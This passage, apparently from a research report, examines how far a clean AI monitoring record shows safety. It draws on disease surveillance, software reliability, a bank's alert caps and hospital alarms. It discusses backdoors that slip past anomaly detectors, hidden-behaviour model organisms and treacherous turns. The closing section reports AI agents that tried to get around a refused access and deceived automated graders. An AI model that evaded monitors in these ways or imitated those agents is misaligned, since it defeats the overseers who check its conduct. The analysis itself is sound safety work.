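The formula leaves out false positives because vets are supposed to investigate every positive result until they confirm or refute it. A clean anomaly record depends on people investigating every alarm in the same way. Meletis and colleagues also note that if an infection is absent, survey data may improve estimates of how often a test gives false positives, but can't show how often it misses infected animals. Similarly, if an AI hasn't behaved dangerously, its clean record may improve estimates of how often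 the monitor raises false alarms, but can't show how often it would miss dangerous behavior.

*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) applied these methods to the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause serious disease in people. No one had ever found it in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. The researchers started with a 50% probability that each country was infected and updated it every year from 2000 to 2009 with a version of Bayes' rule equivalent to the one above. They assumed that the parasite, if present, would infect at least 1% of foxes. By the end of 2009, the probability that Sweden was free of it had reached 99%.

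The parasite was found in Sweden in February 2011, the same month the study appeared. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014) reports that examiners then checked 2,985 foxes shot by hunters and put the prevalence at about 0.1%. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* reports that only one of 3,266 foxes was positive in the yearly monitoring from 2000 to 2010.

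This did not refute the 99%, which applied only to an infection of at least 1% of foxes. Sweden had tested 2,962 foxes by the end of 2009. With a test that catches 80% of infected animals, the chance of finding none would be practically zero at a prevalence of 1%, but about 9% at 0.1%. Wahlström and colleagues had also found that the probability that Sweden was free of infection fell to 54% when they reduced the design prevalence in foxes to 0.05%.

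Anyone who claims that an AI system is free of dangerous mechanisms has to choose how rare a mechanism the claim covers. Six clean months may be good evidence against a mechanism that runs in one conversation out of 10,000, but almost no evidence against one that runs in one out of a billion.

A disease-free population can also become infected after the survey. The usual method therefore reduces the probability of freedom each year by the chance that the infection has been introduced. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* (Baron, Vepkhvadze and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. Tests on 6,559 animals in 2019 and 2020 found no virus. They found antibodies in 23 animals, and some Georgian farmers sold their animals before officials could retest them, but the calculation counted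 all 23 as uninfected. With a design prevalence of 5% and a 5% yearly chance of introduction, the probability of freedom in the sampled areas was 74% in Georgia and 71% in Armenia. Sampling then stopped, and on the same assumptions both figures would fall to about 60% by 2024 and below 50% by 2028. Georgia had an outbreak in 2024, and the virus's genes pointed to a new introduction.

An AI system can acquire a dangerous mechanism through a model update, a new tool or further training. Suppose a clean record has reduced the probability of danger to 0.5%, the best result in the table, and the operator then switches the detector off. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous mechanism, five updates bring the probability back to 10%.

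### Software that has not failed

Engineers who assess aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems also have to interpret long periods without trouble. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they derived the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing as

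t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After six months without a failure, there is an even chance of another six months without one. By the same rule, even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of observation. Civil aviation commonly sets requirements on this scale, demanding fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

The formula assumes that someone would notice every failure. If a detector catches only a share s of dangerous events (its sensitivity), each clean month counts as only s months. After t₀ clean months, the probability of no dangerous event in the next t months is then st₀/(st₀ + t). After six clean months, the chance of six more months without a dangerous event is 32% at a sensitivity of 46%, 22% at 28% and 12% at 14%. But the chance of six more months without a confirmed alarm is 50% at any sensitivity, because the detector misses future events at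 the same rate as past ones. A correct prediction that the record will stay clean therefore doesn't show that the system is safe.

The formula also gives no weight to the possibility that the program has no fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, add that possibility. If the probability of no fault is F, and faulty software fails on each demand with probability f, the chance of surviving n independent demands is

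F + (1 − F)(1 − f)ⁿ.

Someone who is 90% sure that a program has no fault gives it at least a 90% chance of running forever, whereas under the 1993 formula its chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different beliefs about the program. In the 1993 study, an observer who could test for only 1,000 hours and wanted even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially had to believe in those odds before testing began. Much of the confidence in an AI system with a clean record may likewise come from the prior. Someone who began with a 50% probability of danger, rather than 10%, would end at 4% after five independent misses at a sensitivity of 46%, and at 32% after five at 14%.

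### Records that span several settings

Few operators keep the same threshold for six months. To weigh such a record, they have to divide it at each change of setting and use the sensitivity that applied at the time. If misses are independent, the probability that a dangerous system stayed silent throughout is the product

q = (1 − s₁)^n₁ × (1 − s₂)^n₂ × …,

where nᵢ is the number of times the mechanism acted under setting i and sᵢ is the sensitivity of that setting. Suppose it acted once at the original threshold, with a sensitivity of 46%, and four times after the operator had raised the threshold and reduced sensitivity to 14%. Then q is 30%, and the probability of danger is 3.2%. Someone who applied the original 46% to the whole record would get 0.5%.

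Wahlström and colleagues combined their samples in the same way. In Finland, biologists dissected the rodents and probably caught 90% of infections. In Sweden, laymen dissected them, and the researchers estimated that they caught 9%. In a year with 1,000 Swedish rodents, the chance of detecting the parasite through them was about 20%. With Finnish dissectors, it would have been 88%. A table that listed only the number of rodents would not show this difference.

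Operators rarely know when a mechanism would have acted, but they know how much traffic passed under each setting. They can multiply the number of cases under each setting by its sensitivity and add the results. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of danger of 3 divided by that sum. Take a system that handles a million cases a day for 180 days, the first 30 at a sensitivity of 46%, the next 60 at 28% and the last 90 at 14%. Its 180 million cases count as 43 million perfectly checked ones, so the rate of danger is probably below one in 14 million. Had sensitivity stayed at 46%, the limit would have been one in 28 million. Excluded traffic adds nothing to the sum and must be reported separately, because the limit applies only to monitored traffic.

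The product rule fails if misses are shared. If a mechanism always gets the same score and escaped detection at the original threshold, it would also escape at every higher one, so the later months add no evidence. In the example with one early occasion and four late ones, the probability of danger would then be 5.6% instead of 3.2%. If all five occasions came after the threshold was raised, it would be 8.7%. The noisy first month that led the operator to tune the threshold may therefore be the most informative part of the record.

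Evidence from before a change in the AI system itself is harder to reuse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that reuse evidence after a software change by assuming that the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for vehicles that move to a new setting. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the vehicle was 0.844. Another 1,000 from the old setting raised it only to about 0.899, where it levelled off. That limit depended partly on the assessors' starting beliefs, including how far they trusted the old setting as a guide to the new one.

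### Blind spots and mechanisms that never ran

Tuning raises q by moving the threshold past scores that used to raise alarms, and an operator who has kept the scores can undo this. Undoing it helps little if a dangerous mechanism looks like ordinary traffic to the detector, because the detector's sensitivity to that mechanism then equals its false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, five occasions without an alarm reduce the probability of danger from 10% to 9.96%. Lowering the threshold until 5% of harmless cases raised an alarm would reduce the probability to 7.9%, but would produce 50,000 false alarms a day.

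Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found evidence that some mechanisms could be of this kind. They studied language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during the original training. When the text contains a certain sequence of three Latin words, the model switches from English to French or German.

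Attention heads are model components that move information between places in a text. The researchers looked for the heads that carry out the switch. They ran a model on text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the new language. They then repeated the test without a trigger, on passages already in French or German, to find the heads that normally track the language of a text.

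Between three and six of the ten most important heads in each test were the same, depending on the model and the language. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor seems to work largely by activating heads that the model uses whenever it writes French or German. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods based on unusual activations can miss backdoors planted in this way, and that research on such detectors may not apply to them.

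The researchers did not run an anomaly detector, so nobody knows how well one would have done. At least four of the ten heads differed in every comparison, and information about the trigger was already present in the first quarter of each model's layers, where a detector might find it. Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing parts of a model in the same way. Keenan and colleagues did detect several other planted backdoors, so detectors are unlikely to miss every backdoor for this reason.

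Even a modest chance that the detector is blind to a danger limits how far a clean record can lower the probability of that danger. Suppose the detector cannot see 30% of the dangerous mechanisms that a system might contain, and its misses of the rest are independent from one occasion to the next. After five occasions, the probability of danger is 3.5% if the detector's sensitivity to the mechanisms it can see is 46%, and 6.6% if it is 14%. The probability cannot fall below 3.2%, however long the record stays clean.

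The detector also has nothing to detect if nothing has triggered the mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Even a trigger that occurs once every five years on average has a 90% chance of not occurring in any given six months. With such a trigger, a clean six-month record from a perfect detector would lower a 10% probability of danger only to 9.1%.

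Vets face this difficulty with scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats that incubates for a long time and that no test can detect in a living animal. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment of that country's scrapie status, explains that EU law used to recognise countries as free of classical scrapie but now recognises only a "negligible risk".

The outlook is worse if the model changes its behavior in response to oversight. A model that behaves well because people are watching, as in a treacherous turn, would produce a clean record under any detector. If the operator relaxes supervision because of that record, the model may get its first opportunity to misbehave.

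Together, these causes of silence weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no occasion arose and a 50% chance that five did, along with the 30% chance that the detector cannot pick up the mechanism. The probability of danger after a clean record would then be 6.9% at a sensitivity of 46% and 8.3% at 14%. Tuning makes less difference here because the record was already weak evidence before the threshold changed.

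### Alarms that reviewers had already dismissed

An operator may reply that tuning removed only the kinds of alarms that reviewers had already examined and found harmless. If reviewers have read thousands of alarms with scores between the old and new thresholds, and all were false, the operator has a reason to stop reviewing alarms in that range.

The rule of three shows how many reviews this requires. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.59 removes about 3,800 false alarms a day, along with 19% of the dangerous cases. If 20 dangerous cases occur each day, between three and four are among the removed alarms, or about one in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of these alarms. The number grows as dangerous cases become rarer:

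| Dangerous cases | Share of removed alarms that are dangerous | Alarms to review | Time for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 a day | 1 in 20,000 | 61,000 | 2 months |
| 1 a month | 1 in 610,000 | 1.8 million | 5 years |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous case. If they recognise 70%, all the numbers in the last two columns rise by about two-fifths.

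The reply is therefore good if the danger is common. An operator who has reviewed 3,000 such alarms can reasonably rule out a mechanism that acts 20 times a day, provided its scores vary enough for some to fall in that range. But the same reviews would have had about a 0.5% chance of finding a mechanism that acts once a month.

Raising the alarm threshold removes every alarm that scores below the new level, whatever caused it. Even if reviewers found that nearly all the false alarms came from hospital questions about drug doses, a dangerous case from another customer can have the same score, and the higher threshold would remove that alarm too.

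Past reviews also cover only the mechanisms that existed at the time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that judging a new product by its predecessors can mislead because the sample is too small or because the new product does not belong to the population that was sampled. More reviews reduce only the error from a small sample. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. If a model update introduces a mechanism that acts during hospital conversations, that mechanism may produce scores in the same range as the drug questions that reviewers dismissed before the update. The 3,000 earlier verdicts are no evidence about the new mechanism, even though all of them were correct.

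## Measuring what lies below the threshold

An alarm log doesn't show how many dangerous cases the detector missed, so an operator has to collect other evidence to find out. They can run stored traffic through the old settings to see which alarms would have sounded (replay), have people read a sample of the cases that raised no alarm (below-threshold testing), or send the detector cases they know are dangerous (planted test cases).

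### Replaying traffic under the old settings

The simplest form of replay needs only stored scores. The operator applies the original threshold to every score from a given period and counts the alarms it would have produced. In the worked example, the log contains 1,000 false alarms a day both before and after the change, but the later traffic would have produced 4,800 a day at the old threshold. Raising the threshold suppressed 3,800 of them a day, or 79%.

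Replaying traffic at the original threshold can also distinguish records that look the same. Two operators, for example, might both see their false alarms fall from 1,000 a day to 165. The first never changed its threshold, but its traffic became more uniform and the average harmless score fell to −0.5. The second raised its threshold to 3.59 to cope with new customers and kept it there after they left. At the original threshold, the first operator's current traffic still produces 165 alarms a day, so the change in traffic explains its entire drop. The second operator's traffic produces 1,000, so its drop is due entirely to the higher threshold.

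The 79% is the share of the drop in alarms that is due to tuning. It does not estimate how many of the silenced alarms were dangerous, since a replay of entirely harmless traffic would also find about 3,800 alarms. Replay also assumes that the traffic would have been the same under the old settings. But if reviewers had confirmed an alarm on the first day, the operator might have suspended the system, which would have prevented the later alarms.

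An operator who kept only the alarms can't do a full replay. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, an analysis of a hospital's alarm data, estimates that lowering the alarm limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of those alarms, and that lowering the limit for systolic blood pressure from 80 to 75 might remove 68%. It calls these figures hypothetical maximums because the alarm data did not show which readings would have crossed the new limit anyway.

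The operator of an AI system therefore has to store the score of every case, including those that raised no alarm. It also has to record the date of every threshold change, the versions of the detector and the AI system, and every exclusion, mute rule and severity grade. At a million cases a day, six months of scores take up less than a gigabyte.

Replay is harder if the operator rebuilt the detector on new reference data, because the new scores are not comparable with the old threshold. The operator then has to rescore the traffic with the old detector, which requires either stored activations or both the transcripts and a copy of the old model. Storing one set of 4,096 activations per case would take about 1.5 terabytes over six months. Traffic that the operator excluded has no scores and can be scored only from the transcripts, which the operator may have promised customers to delete.

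### Reading cases that raised no alarm

Replay produces a list of silenced alarms that someone still has to read. Below-threshold testing reduces this work by taking a random sample. Reading 300 of the 3,800 silenced cases from one day takes reviewers about 25 hours. If they find nothing dangerous, they can conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous share is below 1%, so up to about 38 of that day's cases could still be dangerous.

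That limit is ten times the number of dangerous cases the worked example puts in this range. With three or four dangerous cases among 3,800, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about three times out of four. Ten daily samples of 300 would lower the limit to about four a day, if the rate of dangerous cases stayed constant.

Reviewers can sample from just under the current threshold or from everything that raised no alarm. The table compares the two methods, assuming 20 dangerous cases a day with an average score of 3 and a current threshold of 3.59.

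| Score | Harmless cases per day | Dangerous cases per day | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 to 3.59 | 3,800 | 3.7 | 3,000 |
| 2.5 to 3.09 | 18,000 | 4.5 | 12,000 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 136,000 | 4.8 | 84,000 |
| Below 1.5 | 841,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 million |

Dangerous cases are most concentrated just below the threshold, so reviewers can find them there with the least effort. But this range contains only about a quarter of the dangerous cases the detector misses. The rest also scored below the old threshold, so the detector would have missed them before any tuning. A sample from just under the threshold is therefore useful for estimating how many more cases the detector misses because of the last increase, but not how many it misses in total.

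Sampling from the whole range would give every missed case a chance of being picked, but reviewers would have to read about 208,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take ten people seven months. If they sampled only 300 cases and found no dangerous ones, there could still be almost 10,000 dangerous cases a day.

Sampling just below the threshold is also more efficient only if the detector tends to give dangerous cases high scores. Some jailbreak families received such ordinary scores that a sample from this range would have contained hardly any of them. An operator can guard against this by sampling every score range, with more reviews near the threshold. To estimate the total, the operator multiplies the dangerous share in each range by the number of cases there and adds the results. The estimate can be very uncertain. If reviewers read 100 cases scoring below 1.5 and find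 one dangerous, the best estimate for that range is 8,400 dangerous cases a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to 46,000.

If reviewers recognise only 70% of dangerous cases, the limit of 38 a day rises to 54. For some mechanisms, the share they recognise could be close to zero. In Christiano's example of the diamond and the perfect fake, a reviewer watching the video would see a diamond in a vault whether the diamond was real or fake.

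### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

Banks have long used below-threshold testing. American banks must file a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they cannot find a reasonable explanation for an unusual transaction. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, then one of the country's largest banks, limited its alerts, measured what it was missing, and then stopped measuring it.

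The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes two tools in the bank's monitoring software. One gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer, much as an anomaly detector would. The other applied 22 rules that looked for particular signs of crime. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring tool to raise a fixed number of alerts each month instead of choosing a threshold. An account with a high score could therefore go unreviewed because enough other accounts scored higher. The bank cut the number of alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

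The caps matched the size of the staff. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on was based increasingly "solely on staffing levels". In 2009, the officer in charge of preventing money laundering told the chief compliance officer that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". The bank's regulator warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to its available staff.

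After an account triggered an alert under one of the 22 rules, the bank also blocked all of those rules from producing another alert on it for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a report. A review of just three rules in 2013 concluded that this block had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. For a bank, such a block does harm even when investigators confirm the first alert, because the bank must report new suspicious activity on an account it has already reported.

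From 2009 to 2014, the bank's software did not monitor Western Union transfers that non-customers sent from its branches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, there were 1.1 million Western Union transactions at the bank in 2012, about half of them by non-customers. The bank considered the transfers one of its riskiest products.

From 2007, staff tested the effect of the rules' caps by sampling alerts from just below the limits and investigating them as usual. In November 2011, they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious-activity report. The complaint gives a range of 30% to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank kept the caps and ended the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed that it was failing to address an ongoing problem.

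The alerts alone gave no sign of this problem, and some managers tried to keep it hidden. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps as a weakness, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps. The bank's checks on the software revealed little more. The employee who managed the software wrote the validation himself, and a colleague signed it after reading it, without testing anything.

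After the caps came to light, the bank replayed old transactions and then reviewed them to see what it should have reported. The work on suppressed alerts led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. Of these, 987 came from several six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014, and 541 from a separate review of the rules between September 2015 and February 2016. The true total must be higher, because the caps had lasted for years. A consultant estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the scoring tool's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500.

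The share of silenced alerts that proved suspicious depended heavily on where people looked. In the bank's own tests just below the limits, it was 50%. The consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 accounts (38%) that the rules had flagged but the caps had silenced, and in 21 of 97 (22%) that the scoring tool had silenced. The full look-back, which also covered high-risk customers and Western Union, produced 24,179 alerts and 2,121 reports, about one report for every 11 alerts. These figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different tools and periods and use different definitions. Still, applying the 50% rate to all of the look-back's alerts would have predicted about 12,000 reports.

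FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million. It separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000, noting that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

The case differs from the worked example in its cause. The bank limited alerts to suit its workload, and nothing in the government's account suggests that a harmless change in customers' behaviour had caused a surge in false alarms. The tests were also much easier than they would be for an AI system. When half of the silenced alerts are suspicious, five reviews have a 97% chance of finding at least one, while the worked example needs about 3,000 reviews for a similar chance. The bank's investigators also knew what a suspicious transaction looked like. A reviewer who reads an AI system's transcripts may not know what a dangerous mechanism looks like, and could miss several examples of one in a sample.

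### Hospital alarms and known emergencies

Hospitals have reduced alarms for a better reason. Between 85% and 99% of hospital alarms are false or require no action, according to an estimate cited by Goel, Poole and colleagues (2016) in *Safety Analysis of Proposed Data-Driven Physiologic Alarm Parameters for Hospitalized Children*. Earlier studies had shown that looser limits reduce the number of alarms, but Goel and colleagues say none had formally checked whether important alarms were lost too. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* argues that future studies should have to show both that alarms fall and that patients stay safe.

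The researchers used heart rates and breathing rates from 7,202 children on ordinary wards at a children's hospital in Stanford to set new limits for each age group at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The existing limits came from a general reference table. Among 2,287 other patients, the number of readings outside the limits fell from 43,285 with the old limits to 19,240 with the new ones, a drop of 56%.

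They then applied both sets of limits to 148 known emergencies from a single year. In 128 of them, staff had called a rapid response team, and in the other 20, the child's heart or breathing had stopped. In the 12 hours before the emergency, 144 of the children had at least one abnormal reading under the old limits, compared with 138 under the new ones. The new limits missed eight children whom the old ones had flagged, and flagged two whom the old ones had missed. Medical records showed that staff had noticed all eight through other signs, such as low blood oxygen or an abnormal blood test.

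U.S. Bank's staff could count only what they found in a sample of silenced alerts. The hospital already had a list of emergencies, so the researchers could calculate sensitivity, which was 97% before the change and 93% after. They concluded that the new limits were as safe as the old.

Those percentages make both sets of limits look better than they are. By design, the new limits put about 10% of heart rates and 10% of breathing rates out of range. If readings were independent, a healthy child with three of each in 12 hours would have about a 47% chance of at least one abnormal reading. Some of the 138 children were probably flagged by chance. The comparison also used the readings that nurses wrote down. Bonafide, Brady and Daymont (2016) point out in an editorial about the study, *Physiologic Monitor Alarms for Children*, that nurses tend to record more stable values than the monitors do.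 They consider it nearly impossible to show from old records that new alarm limits are safe, and recommend a trial on one ward first.

*Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* (2017) describes such a trial on a 20-bed ward, mostly for children with heart disease. Heart-rate alarms fell by 17% and breathing-rate alarms by 53%. In the Stanford records, readings outside the limits had fallen by 45% and 61%, although those limits may have differed from the trial's. During the trial there were 57 calls to the rapid response team, eight breathing emergencies and no cardiac arrests. Every patient who would have been out of range under the old limits was also out of range under the new ones. This is reassuring, but there were at most 65 events, so the new limits could still miss about one in 22 emergencies that the old ones would have flagged.

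Known failures are also a selected sample. A child whose condition worsened and then improved before anyone called for help is not on the Stanford list. Goel and colleagues note that they did not check whether the new limits would miss children who needed other treatment or an unplanned move to intensive care. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a measure that avoids this problem. While staff at a Mayo Clinic neonatal unit changed the alarm limits and delays, they tracked how much of the time babies' blood oxygen stayed within its target range. This measure covers every baby, including those who never had an emergency. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a dangerous mechanism in an AI system.

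The bias can be large if the detector itself found most of the known failures. Suppose 20 dangerous cases occur and 12 of them raise an alarm, so sensitivity is 60%. If users later report two of the eight that the detector missed, the operator knows of 14 dangerous cases and calculates a sensitivity of 12/14, or 86%. Counting only the failures that users reported would reduce the bias. If users report a quarter of all dangerous cases, whether or not there was an alarm, they report five, and about three of those will have raised an alarm. This gives the right sensitivity on average, but only if users are as likely to notice the cases that the detector misses as the ones it catches. Blatant failures are probably easier for both users and the detector to notice, which would make this estimate too high as well.

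### Planting dangerous cases

An operator with a clean record has no confirmed failures to examine, but can mix cases known to be dangerous into current traffic without telling the reviewers. The operator then counts how many of these cases raise an alarm and how many of those the reviewers confirm. If 28 out of 100 raise an alarm, the detector's estimated sensitivity is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 37%. If the reviewers confirm only 20 of the 28, the detector and reviewers together catch 20% of the planted cases.

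Unlike someone reading unlabelled transcripts, a tester who plants cases already knows which ones are dangerous, and a hundred planted cases contain as many dangerous examples as reviewers might find in millions of ordinary ones. Planted cases also measure sensitivity at the current threshold and on current traffic, provided that they have the same mix of languages, lengths and tools as the rest of the traffic. If the detector and traffic have stayed the same, the operator can compare the planted cases' scores with each earlier threshold and estimate sensitivity for every part of the record.

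The estimate applies only to mechanisms like the planted ones. Using one backdoor a hundred times measures precisely how well the detector catches that backdoor, but gives very little information about any other. For example, testing the MTK detector on Llama-3 with only AutoDAN attacks would have suggested near-perfect sensitivity, while testing it with only SAA attacks would have suggested almost none.

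To test for a mechanism inside the model rather than an attack in the prompt, researchers have to train a model that contains such a mechanism, called a model organism. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. Because the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them to hide it, again in two ways.

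An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Tools that examine or change a model's internal activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confessing. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. The most successful tool had another AI write varied openings for the model to continue. With it, the agent's success rate reached 87% on the same document-trained models but rose only modestly on the demonstration-trained ones.

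These agents searched a model for a hidden behaviour, which is a different task from scoring live traffic. But the two groups had the same behaviours and differed only in how they were planted. An operator who tested a detector on one group could be quite wrong about how well it would work on the other, let alone on a mechanism that nobody had planted.

Training can also change a test model in ways unrelated to the hidden behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two collections of models released by other researchers. In one pair, both models showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. They also tried to uncover the behaviour in 19 models from the same collection using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It worked better on models that had kept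 more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A damaged test model could therefore make the logit lens look less effective than it would be on a healthy one.

A test can also overestimate an anomaly detector. Some of the models that had learned from documents carried traces of the planted subject in their activations even when they processed unrelated text. A detector might react to these traces, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had recognised the behaviour.

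Wang and colleagues recommend comparing every test model with the original for knowledge, quality of conversation, and how natural its reasoning and activations look. They also reduce the damage by averaging the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the two models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

The model keeps the full planted behaviour when q is 1 and is the original model again when q is 0. An operator could use the same formula to plant a mechanism at several strengths and find where the detector stops detecting it. The operator would learn more about subtle mechanisms this way than from one strong example, though the subtle ones tested would all be weaker versions of the same mechanism.

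A real mechanism might have a quite different origin. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave only in certain contexts, and compares this to a backdoor that a model learns by accident from its training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the question of how well existing detectors work on backdoors that arise naturally. It also suggests that an untampered model can learn misleading patterns from unrepresentative training data, and that a detector may then flag it as if someone had planted a backdoor. An operator who investigated such an alarm and found no sign of tampering might dismiss it as false, even though the model had a real weakness that an attacker could use.

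## What AI developers' published monitoring records disclose

Outsiders can't replay a developer's traffic or plant test cases in it, so they depend on what the developer publishes. In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring the coding agents its own staff use, which write and run code and can reach some of the company's internal systems. In June and July, other OpenAI agents got into an Australian government website and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Readers can use the reports on those two incidents to check what the March record covered.

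### Five months of coding agents

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

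The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes after a session ends, it reads the whole conversation, including the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It then assigns a category and severity, and people review only the suspicious cases.

This monitor looks for particular kinds of misconduct instead of comparing activity with reference data as a mechanistic anomaly detector does, so an unfamiliar topic shouldn't raise an alarm by itself. It also checks only what the agent read, wrote and did, and would miss a mechanism that left no trace there. But for both, whether a record is clean depends on a threshold. Here the threshold is the severity grade, so a case that the monitor grades as moderate leaves the record at the highest grade clean.

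### What the March figures allow a reader to calculate

**Alarm criteria.** According to Tarre, the monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. He doesn't give the monitor's instructions or the boundary between moderate and highest severity. With a language-model monitor, a new model version or a reworded instruction can move that boundary without anyone changing a numerical threshold. Tarre refers to the monitor's "latest version", so earlier versions probably covered part of the five months. Readers would need the dates of those changes to weigh each part of the record by how sensitive the monitor was at the time.

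He does report one change to the agents. An agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the refusal, and OpenAI concluded that its own prompt had encouraged this. After OpenAI revised the prompt, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. An improvement like this would reduce the number of alerts, but so would making the monitor more lenient, and a reader could not tell which had happened from the count alone.

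Tarre gives no false-positive rate, but his figures imply a maximum at the moderate grade. If there were 20 million runs and all 1,000 alerts were false, the rate would be 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the worked example. The 1,000 alerts average only about seven a day, so at that grade OpenAI would hardly have needed to raise the threshold because it had too few reviewers. However, strict grading may be the reason there were so few alerts, and Tarre does not say how many received a lower grade.

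OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misconduct in open-ended real traffic. The latest monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real deployment in several respects.

The value of a perfect score depends on the number of attempts, which Tarre does not give. If a monitor catches all of k independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to that kind of attempt is at least 0.05^(1/k). This lower bound is 74% for ten attempts and 97% for a hundred. The rule of three would limit the expected number of highest-severity cases in the five months to about three at a sensitivity of 97%, and to 30 at a sensitivity of 10%. The alert counts give no reason to prefer either sensitivity.

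The 0.1% of traffic that OpenAI's monitoring missed was mainly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, that could be as many as 20,000, and unusual setups may well produce more than their share of unusual behaviour. More importantly, the 99.9% figure covers only internal coding, not the agents that OpenAI runs when it trains and tests its models.

### The comparison with employee reports

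OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that people might never have noticed. This comparison resembles the hospital study that tested alarm limits on known emergencies. If the employees' reports were a random sample of misconduct, five reports would support a sensitivity of at least 55%, and 59 reports a sensitivity of at least 95%. Tarre doesn't say how many reports there were.

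They were not a random sample, since employees report what they happen to notice. One reader of OpenAI's account objected that this was a low bar and asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. Without such tests, the reader argued, nobody could tell whether the worst behaviour was absent or the monitor had never faced a strong enough attack.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack. Current models seem to have little control over their chain of thought, so the monitor should detect them planning it. The researcher added that OpenAI was giving high priority to testing the monitor, including against models trained to obscure their reasoning.

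Later evidence partly supports this reply. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, found that agents that tried to deceive automated graders were highly explicit about it in their chains of thought. But the reply applies only to misconduct that a model plans in writing. A backdoor that responds to a trigger doesn't need a written plan, and future models may learn to hide their plans.

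Another reader worried that a scheming model would not report a copy of itself. The researcher answered that several monitors, some of them older models, check every run. This helps only if the older models notice things the newest one misses.

### The Medicare portal

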